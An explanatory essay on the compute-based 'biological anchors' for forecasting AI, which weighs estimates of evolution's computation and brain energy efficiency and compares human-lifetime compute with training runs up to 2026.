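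*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is partly a reply to this guess. It attributes the human advantage to prior knowledge, planning with a model of the world, innate drives and size. Several of these require more computation, so its author thinks that training a human-level system will probably take at least a thousand times what the best gaming card can supply. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives another reason to doubt that a far better algorithm remains to be found. It puts a 30-year human "training run" at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP and adds that artificial networks trained with that much computation already capture much, though not all, of human intelligence. If so, existing methods may not be very far behind the brain's. Byrnes would answer that these networks still lack the part of human intelligence that matters.

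A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a brain-like method might appear but questions how efficient it would be at first. The commenter argues that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet reaching the present systems still took years of research. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would be different because once researchers understood the outline, they could look up the brain's remaining tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. The commenter finds this possible but unlikely, and suggests that an early version might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Developers would probably run it on a large cluster, perhaps with a language model, long before anyone could train it on a gaming card. The compute of a thousand lifetimes is 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure Cotra reached by assuming engineers would do worse than nature.

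## Whether evolution's search can be counted in floating-point operations

The evolution anchor is Cotra's attempt to count what the lifetime total leaves out, the computation behind natural selection's search for the human brain.

### Where 10⁴¹ comes from

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and by the computation each performs per second. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds) ago. She bases the population on nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive today. She assumes each worm performs 10⁴ FLOP/s, a little over one operation per second for each of the roughly 7,500 synapses in the best-studied species.

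10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Treating the average animal as a worm is reasonable because worms are so numerous. By these figures, the world's nematodes together perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, while seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴. For most of history there were far fewer people. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human population before farming at under ten million, which would make the human total less than a thousandth of the worms'. Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other and expects that more research could easily improve the inputs.

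Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of worms. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. A program that treats whole groups of neurons as units might need only about 1 FLOP/s per neuron. A very simple model of a single neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and one that follows the voltage in many parts of each cell might need 10¹⁰. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total ranges from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵¹ FLOP.

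(They express their own range as a speed, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for a computer that would finish the job in a year, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's total. The inputs they list give 10³⁴ at the low end, not 10³¹.)

The low end agrees with Cotra's estimate. The ten orders of magnitude above it come entirely from the choice of neuron model, since the assumptions about the animals and their lives stay the same. Brette's difficulty with counting the brain's operations therefore also arises when counting the operations of every brain that ever existed.

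### The world the animals lived in

In a review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin says that rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating brains, a complex environment, and bodies to connect them. Given the state of virtual reality, she doesn't expect the environment and bodies to be a technological obstacle, but she thinks they could take up a significant fraction of the computation.

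Nuño Sempere raised the same objection in a blog post and suggested some existing simulations as a guide. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), a review of the criticisms, calculates how much computation his examples would add. A computer that can run the game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and the supercomputer used for one global atmospheric simulation performs about 4 × 10¹³. Running them for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP respectively, both less than a hundred-billionth of 10⁴¹.

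One game of Minecraft is a very coarse model of a planet, though. The table shows how the total computation grows if more places or animals each get a computer of that power.

| Who or what gets a Minecraft-grade computer | Number of computers | FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth | 1 | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Each of ten billion large animals | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10³⁷ |
| Each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface | 5 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ |
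| Each insect | 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Each nematode | 10²¹ | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |

Simulating the environment starts to matter at around one such computer for every ten-metre square, which would add a quarter to Cotra's total. If every worm needs its own environment, simulating those environments would take most of the computation.

Nobody knows how detailed the simulated environment would need to be. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They note that AI programs already often develop in very abstract settings, such as simple games. A sceptic might insist on realistic physics, which evolution didn't have to compute, and simulating it would require enormously more computation. Letting simulated brains control robots in the real world wouldn't avoid the problem, because robots operate in real time and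 might need millions of years to repeat the important developments.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then gave up. They would have had to decide which microbes mattered, how much of the Earth's surface to include and which uneventful periods of history to skip. They also realised that even a successful answer wouldn't serve their purpose, because it would reflect their guesses about what would have been enough for evolution rather than what evolution used.

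A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose went to the opposite extreme, arguing that a true upper limit has to include a simulation of molecules because mutation changes DNA. The blogger starts with 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover all other life and its surroundings, and allows 1 FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary. They also think 1 FLOP per atom per second is far too little, because atoms affect one another and the computation needed therefore grows faster than the number of atoms.

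### Sunlight as a budget

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, started from energy instead of counting animals. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space, the budget would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.

Erdil then made several reductions:

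- two to three orders of magnitude because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four to five because real systems are much less efficient than the limit;
- two to three because most of the energy did nothing for evolution;
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

One estimate of the computation in evolution's search is 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Using the largest value for every reduction in the estimate lowers the total to 10⁴³, and using the smallest raises it to 10⁴⁶.

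Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a person, reasoning that people get more computation per joule than the Earth does on average. They calculated upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the energy in a person's food and 6 × 10⁴⁰ from the energy the brain uses. Their best guesses are much lower, about 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷. The upper bounds are close to Cotra's 10⁴¹, which looks like confirmation from an independent method.

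The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. Erdil's reductions already imply between 3 × 10¹² and 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, so switching to the brain's efficiency can't by itself lower his total by four orders of magnitude. At that efficiency, the whole energy budget for a billion years would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. To reach 6 × 10⁴⁰, one must also assume that less than a millionth of the energy went into computing, or that brains compute far more slowly than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Such a small share is believable, since most sunlight only warms the land, sea and air, but assuming it amounts to guessing how much nervous tissue the planet supported, which Cotra was trying to estimate from the number of worms.

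Evolution's energy budget also can't set an upper limit on what a rerun would require, because simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. Ahuja and Schmidt raise this as a possibility, and the molecular estimate shows how large the difference could be. Even at 3 kelvin and perfect efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy would be enough for only about 10⁵⁶ bit erasures, far too few for a simulation of 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The real molecules needed no more energy than the Earth had.

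### The chance that the Earth was lucky

Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one where only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, the inhabitants of a successful planet would find that their own ancestors had evolved intelligence. If success is rare, 10⁴¹ FLOP is the amount of computation used in a lucky run, and someone who repeated evolution with the same amount should expect to fail.

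Erdil concluded that accounting for the planets where evolution failed would probably raise Cotra's total by no more than six orders of magnitude, to at most 10⁴⁷. The estimate is based on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which evolution has to pass about six very unlikely steps and roughly one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space. The correction is much smaller than a factor of 10²⁰ because one long run of evolution keeps the steps it has already passed, which makes it far more useful than many short ones. While success remains unlikely, the chance of passing all six steps rises with the sixth power of the time available, so a run about 2,000 times as long would make up for odds of one in 10²⁰. If there were only three steps, the run would have to be about five million times as long.

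He also gave a reason for making no correction. In Hanson's model the unlikely steps are evenly spaced on average, so the last one should have happened around 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, they came too quickly to have been one of these steps.

Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that the selection effect can't distort. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. Yet octopuses can remember, communicate visually and use tools, and their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. This counts against the idea that memory and tool use were extremely hard to evolve from that worm. It doesn't show whether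 the worm's own nervous system was hard to evolve, because all these animals inherited theirs from it. The step from a crow's abilities to a person's could also have required luck, since no other living species has reached human level.

How much such evidence is needed depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from a class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence of how rare such planets are. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that our existence is evidence for hypotheses under which there are many observers. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers as in the hard case, so this assumption raises the odds of easy evolution by about the same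 factor, which is too large for any fossil evidence to outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. They find that without the Self-Indication Assumption, the evidence rules out many particular ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not the general possibility that it is hard.

### A wasteful way to search

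All these corrections except Ahuja and Schmidt's raise the total or leave it unchanged. Yudkowsky thinks the total was far too high to begin with. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he recalls someone calculating in about 2006 that evolution had used 10⁴³ operations, though he isn't sure of the exponent. He thought then that the figure was ridiculously large. He hadn't foreseen that researchers would train AI by gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that backpropagation makes possible, but he argues that he didn't need to. Copying evolution was attractive because it required no idea of how to design a mind, and people were bound to get some ideas. He concludes that anyone could have predicted that the figure would turn out too high, rather than treating it as equally likely to be wrong in either direction.

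Gradient descent can be far more efficient than random mutation. Running a randomly mutated model with a billion parameters shows only whether that set of changes helped. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as two more runs and shows which way to move every parameter, which would take a billion runs to find by changing one parameter at a time. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10 per cent to 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

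But gradient descent works only where someone can define an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, while natural selection needs only some animals to leave more offspring than others. Cotra's evolution hypothesis applies if researchers can't do much better than natural selection at finding some critical ability, such as learning quickly, even though they can do much better at finding many other things.

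GPT-4's developers did much better than evolution. Training the model took only as much computation as Cotra's ancestral animals perform in two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt say that someone who applied the anchor blindly would expect such a system to be about as capable as a nematode. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because it learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced.

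Even someone who had to imitate natural selection could do it less wastefully than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and that lethal mutations keep recurring. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in dangerous surroundings animals often die before they benefit from learning, so selection often works against intelligence. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

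Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". Cutting Cotra's total by 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, the work of one human brain for ten seconds, so savings that large make sense only for the most detailed simulations in Shulman and Bostrom's range. Cotra did not reduce her total to account for savings. She also left out the precursors of neurons and the computation needed to simulate DNA, which for the simplest animals might exceed the computation needed to simulate their nervous systems. She let these omissions offset one another and called this an "easy fudge".

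A more basic difficulty than waste is that the computation a search needs depends on the method as well as the target. A genome of 750 million bytes has about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible forms. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Evolution therefore tried almost none of the possibilities, and succeeded because small improvements led to others. A different method would take a different path through the possibilities. Lin proposed describing the range of brain designs open to evolution and asking how much computation various search methods would need to find a human-like one. That would measure the difficulty of the problem more directly, but she doubts that anyone yet knows how to describe the range.

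### One quantity or several

Some of the spread in these figures comes from missing data. The number of nematodes, for example, is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, and a better census would narrow it. But the figures are mostly estimates of different quantities. Both 10⁴¹ and 10⁶⁰ could be correct, the first for a coarse simulation of nervous systems and the second for a simulation of molecules. Erdil's 10⁴⁵ is an estimate of how much computation the Earth's energy could have powered, and his correction for luck concerns how much a typical planet would need. Yudkowsky is talking about a search by people, whose computation would have to be estimated separately even if everyone agreed on evolution's.

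Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need to produce human-level intelligence by simulating something like evolution. An upper limit on training compute requires the second figure. To get it from Cotra's total of 10⁴¹, a forecaster would have to add the computation needed to simulate the environment and an allowance for luck, then subtract whatever waste people could avoid. On the estimates above, the additions could raise the total by anything from nothing to more than seven orders of magnitude, and nobody has a good basis for estimating the reduction, so the result could be well above or well below Cotra's total.

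Floating-point operations (FLOP) can measure any simulation of evolution that somebody specifies in full, including the animals, the neuron model, the environment and the test for success. Evolution itself provides only the animals, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is the amount of computation in one particular simulation. A forecaster who uses that figure as an upper bound has to argue that this simulation would work.

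## Whether differences in energy use and hardware undo the comparison

A joule is the same amount of energy in a brain as in a chip, so energy might seem a firmer unit for comparing them than the floating-point operation. There is also a physical link between energy and computation, the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

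Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary arithmetic often erases bits. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum loses information, because a sum of 7 could have come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5.

At 20 watts, a brain has enough energy for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Open Philanthropy lists this reasoning as one of four methods that Carlsmith's study uses to estimate how many FLOP/s would match the brain. If one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed for evolution, the ceiling for the brain is between 7 × 10¹⁸ and 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist says anyone who thinks the brain's work takes much more than 10²²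 FLOP/s would need to address this argument about energy.

The upper limit is probably far too high to serve as an estimate. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using it might be like using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still found it a helpful answer to people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. A machine that never erased information could escape the limit, and some engineers work on such "reversible" computers. One of them, Michael Frank, still considers the limit a reasonable upper bound for the brain, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020).

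### Half a million times the limit

Yudkowsky claims in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane after every spike. He contrasts this with the enzyme ATP synthase, which may be close to 100 per cent efficient but has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve. The brain's "software" for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expects it to be less than 1 per cent efficient.

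In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, disputes the figure. He argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what a conventional computer of its size could achieve. He first points out that a switch using only the Landauer minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts, gives the wrong answer almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails about once in a hundred times, and a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt.

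Cannell says that a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by its weight with up to 8 bits of precision. A synapse represents numbers by quantities of ions, so random variation in those quantities limits its precision, and 8 bits requires about 100,000 ions. He estimates that all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that sending signals along the brain's wiring needs up to another watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts.

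His multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, roughly 300,000 times the minimum needed to erase one bit. This is close to Yudkowsky's factor of half a million. The two could therefore nearly agree on how much energy a synapse uses and still disagree on how much of it is wasted. If a synaptic event does one bit's worth of work, almost all the energy is wasted, but if it does a full multiplication with ions, very little is.

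Yudkowsky and Cannell argued about this in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Yudkowsky asked how a synapse that releases about 10,000 molecules per spike and then has to pump them back could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores its weight and updates it as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do the same.

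*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, points out that no law of physics requires multiplication to use large numbers of ions. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. A machine can also recover the extra energy that keeps a bit reliable. Moving information has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that brains and today's chips dissipate the energy that could in principle be recovered, and that he was describing machines of that kind. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

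The reply is right about the physics. Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines may still hold, but it depends heavily on the number of bits, because his own formula requires about four times as many ions for each extra bit of precision. He cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and at that precision a synapse would need only about 1,000 ions. He thinks the average would fall less, because the most precise synapses use most of the energy. Two physicists consulted for Carlsmith's study also doubted that the brain is near the Landauer limit. Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit down its axon. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel makes a similar point about the nerves that carry the signal to kick a leg.

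### Energy per operation and operations per task

Even if Cannell is right that every synapse uses about as little energy as it can, the brain might still use far more synaptic events than a task needs. One reader of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* objected that Cannell had shown that neurons give up speed to save energy, while Yudkowsky's claim was about the amount of computation. In the prize discussion, another reader pointed out that engineers can remove many parts of a large artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and expected the same to be true of neurons. Cannell replied that a student's first program also wastes much of a chip's work, but people still count its FLOP in the usual way.

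Yudkowsky's argument has a similar gap, because the energy used to pump ions determines how many joules a spike takes, but not how many spikes a thought takes. He may be right that the brain's software is inefficient, but that claim has to rest on his other arguments, such as that the software evolved recently.

Multiplication shows how much the two kinds of efficiency can differ. A person who spends three minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper uses about 3,600 joules in the brain alone. A solar-powered calculator with enough digits would need less than a thousandth of a joule. Even if synapses were perfectly efficient multipliers, the person would use millions of times more energy, because the brain has no circuit for long multiplication and has to use an enormous number of synaptic events to do the work of one.

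### One training run in two units

A brain that uses 20 watts consumes 2 × 10¹⁰ joules over 10⁹ seconds, the period used to calculate the plain lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP. The comparison is with a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times as large as GPT-4's.

The energy for such a run depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If developers get a third of its top speed, the run takes 1.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or nearly six months on 100,000 chips.

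Epoch AI, in an estimate of the resources behind xAI's model Grok 4, puts an H100's maximum power at 700 watts. It multiplies this by 2.03 for other computer equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then takes three-quarters of the result because chips rarely draw full power. That comes to about 1,280 watts per chip. The run therefore uses about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules. (For Grok 4 itself, Epoch AI estimates 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules, which would power a brain for about 56,000 of these 32-year lifetimes.)

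| | One brain, 32 years | Training run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Energy (joules) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | about 100,000 |

The ratios differ by a factor of about 200 because, on these assumptions, the brain performs 200 times as many FLOP per joule. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. In this example, the energy difference is the product of a factor of 500 in the number of operations and a factor of 200 in the energy per operation.

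The energy ratio is much more certain than the ratio in operations, because scientists can measure the brain's power without deciding how many FLOP a synaptic event counts as. But it depends on what one includes. Leaving out the switches, cooling and other equipment lowers it to about 40,000, and counting the person's whole body, at roughly 100 watts, lowers the original figure to about 20,000. The ratio in operations could be anywhere from 50,000 to 5 across Carlsmith's range for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the bottom of his range, the brain would perform only about twice as many FLOP per joule as the chips, so the two ratios would differ by only about a factor of two.

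But the energy ratio, though more certain, is less useful for forecasting training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. If developers repeated the run on chips five years newer, with the same data and arithmetic, the energy ratio would fall from 100,000 to about 18,000. The ratio in operations would still be 500, and the model would learn the same things. At that pace, the factor of 200 between the two ratios would disappear in about 16 years without any improvement in how machines learn.

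Energy matters more for cost, though perhaps not by much. A participant in the prize discussion said that a human-level AI using 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. That much power, about 20 kilowatts, costs $2 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

### A billion steps in a row

Chips and neurons also differ in speed. Yudkowsky writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and that a few rare kinds, such as those bats use for echolocation, reach 1,000. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain can perform no more than about 100 sequential steps in the time it takes to perceive something. A chip can perform about a billion sequential steps every second. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once.

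Yudkowsky argues that converting between serial and parallel computation is asymmetric. A machine that performs 1,000 operations one after another can do the work of 1,000 units operating side by side, because it can take their tasks in turn. The reverse often fails, because if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, 999 of the units sit idle. He imagines running a spreadsheet on a computer that manages only 100 steps a second. It might need a billion processors to be usable, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently require that much computation. Similarly, the brain may use many operations to get around its slowness, and a skilled programmer with a fast chip could leave them out.

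The argument is sound where such shortcuts exist, but nobody knows how much of human thought has them. Current AI also makes limited use of the advantage. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers in sequence, which is close to the brain's 100 steps, and its chips do most of their work in parallel within each layer. Long chains of written reasoning add sequential steps, but each token still requires a pass through the whole network.

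The speed of a sequential machine is also limited by how quickly it can fetch data. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that even a perfectly dense processor and memory, ten centimetres on a side, could manage only a few billion operations a second if each one needed a value from a random place in memory, because signals can't travel faster than light. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, such a machine could do everything a brain does, but hundreds of thousands of times more slowly. Cannell thinks brains are slow because running faster would take more energy. He estimates that a brain-like machine running at a billion steps a second would need about 10 megawatts.

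### Bits, zeros and memory

Even among machines, one FLOP can represent different amounts of work. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the ordinary method takes 256 single-bit products and multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16, but each multiplication counts as one FLOP. Chips that support both formats can typically do about four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so two developers could each report 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP even though one used about four times as much chip time as the other.

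In the prize discussion, Cannell describes how developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones, and he expects them to end up at about 4 bits, which is similar to the precision of a synapse. If he is right, a FLOP in a future training run will resemble a synaptic event more closely than a FLOP in an older run did, but it will also do less computation.

Another difference is that a standard artificial network uses every parameter on every token, even where it multiplies by zero, while a synapse is active only when a spike reaches it. A program that copied the brain's connections and calculated all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses 100 times a second would perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ synaptic operations per second. At Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, a program that calculated only the synapses reached by spikes would need 100 to 1,000 times fewer.

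The wasteful version suits chips better because of memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch stored numbers. According to Cannell, a GPU (the kind of chip used to train AI) can do about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from its main memory. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with 1,000 rows each takes about 2 billion arithmetic operations but only about 3 million memory operations, so the chip stays busy. Multiplying one such table by a single column takes about 2 million arithmetic operations but requires fetching a million numbers from memory, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for them.

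A brain avoids most of the movement of weights by storing each one at the synapse that uses it. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that moving all the weights of a brain-sized network three centimetres across a GPU, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. A single chip from 2021 could do arithmetic fast enough to run such a network at the brain's pace, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 chips together could hold the network, and they would be fast enough to run 1,000 copies at once.

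Cannell estimated that the GPUs Nvidia made in 2021 could perform as many FLOP/s as 5 million brains, but had only enough memory for about 5,000 separate brain-sized networks. Memory limits training less because developers process many examples together and use each weight many times after fetching it. The comparison in FLOP is therefore more reliable for a training run than for a single copy of a model working alone.

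### How far the exchange rate can move

Some of these differences have only a limited effect on how many FLOP a synaptic event is equivalent to. Numerical precision might change that number by a factor of 4 or 16, and sparse activity by 100 to 1,000. Limited memory bandwidth can make a calculation take about 1,000 times longer in the worst case, but it doesn't change the number of FLOP. These factors don't all apply at once or all push in the same direction. A forecaster can allow for them by using a wider range, and Carlsmith's range for the brain already spans a factor of 10,000.

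A slow parallel system's disadvantage on sequential work has no fixed limit. It grows with the number of dependent steps, and adding neurons doesn't reduce it. The same applies to the gap created when a machine uses a different method. For vision, Moravec found a roughly steady exchange rate between nervous tissue and computer instructions. For long multiplication, a person manages less than one operation a second while the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the rate is more than a thousand trillion to one. No single rate covers both tasks, and nobody knows what the rate would be for scientific research or running a company.

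A rate measured on one kind of task is therefore most trustworthy for machines that do similar tasks in a roughly brain-like way, with large networks of weighted connections. For a machine that works differently, the brain's FLOP/s could be far more than it needs. This matters less when the brain's figure is used as an upper limit, because the asymmetry Yudkowsky describes favours chips. Given enough memory and time, a fast sequential machine can carry out a parallel computation step by step, but a brain can't use a chip's shortcuts.

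## What happened once training runs passed the lifetime estimate

When Cotra published her forecast in 2020, nobody had trained a model with as much computation as one brain performs between birth and age 32. Developers have since far exceeded that amount, so some claims on both sides can be checked against events.

### Twenty lifetimes, then five hundred

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. That is a tenth of the plain lifetime total of 10²⁴. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. The first model Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The table converts these figures into 32-year lifetimes, using both Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and the top of his range.

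| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes, brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Lifetimes, brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10²³ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | over 10²⁶ | over 100 | over 1 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 5 |

Training runs had passed the central estimate of a human lifetime's computation by 2023, but they did not pass the top of the range until February 2025. Until then, a defender of the lifetime hypothesis could still say that nobody had tried enough computation.

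Some published estimates of training compute are poor evidence on whether a model's ability follows its compute. Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but labels the figure low-precision, because it worked backwards from the model's benchmark scores. That method assumes that ability follows compute, so the resulting estimate can't be used to show it.

The figures also cover only the final training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more in total to develop it, counting experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. Comparing training runs with human lifetimes leaves out those experiments, much as the lifetime estimate leaves out evolution.

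No public estimates comparable to those in the table exist for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much computing capacity five large developers use, but the estimates combine what each company uses for research, training and serving customers.

### What the models can do

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, so Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-4 is about twice GPT-5's. They also report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

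AI models' abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics in September 2026, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked it below Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates a model by the longest tasks it can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest that METR's tasks could measure reliably. That is far longer than GPT-3 could manage, but a model that fails half of all two-day tasks can't yet replace a person in most jobs. The world economy also isn't growing ten times as fast as before, which was Cotra's test for a transformative model.

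The simplest version of the lifetime hypothesis has therefore failed for the methods developers use. Training runs with 20 and 500 lifetimes' worth of computation did not produce a system that could do everything a person can do remotely. Cotra was right to add a margin to the plain total. These runs don't test Byrnes's prediction, which was about a different algorithm that nobody has found.

Moravec's forecast failed earlier and more clearly. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec says that an error of an order of magnitude or two would shift his predicted date of 2010 by only about seven years. The supercomputer Fugaku, in service since 2020, is 40,000 times as fast as Moravec estimated the brain to be. His hardware forecast held up well. A V100, which costs about $10,000, performs ten times as many operations per second as he expected $10,000 to buy by 2020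 or 2030. Kurzweil's expectations about cheap hardware have also held up well, but his best-known date for human-level AI, 2029, has not yet come.

### How much the absence proves

Soon after Cotra's report came out, a commenter read its lifetime anchor as giving a 22 per cent chance that the computing power then available was already enough for transformative AI. AlphaStar's training run had used 10²³ FLOP, as much as a brain performs in about three years, yet no transformative model existed. The commenter took this as evidence that the requirement was probably much higher, and found the evolution anchor, which gave an even chance of transformative AI by 2090, more realistic.

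This update is in the right direction but much too large. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 per cent. If it implied a 22 per cent chance of success by 2020 and the other anchors implied almost none, seeing no success should lower that weight to about 4 per cent. The lost percentage point is spread across all the other anchors in proportion to their weights, so the observation doesn't favour the evolution anchor over a neural network anchor.

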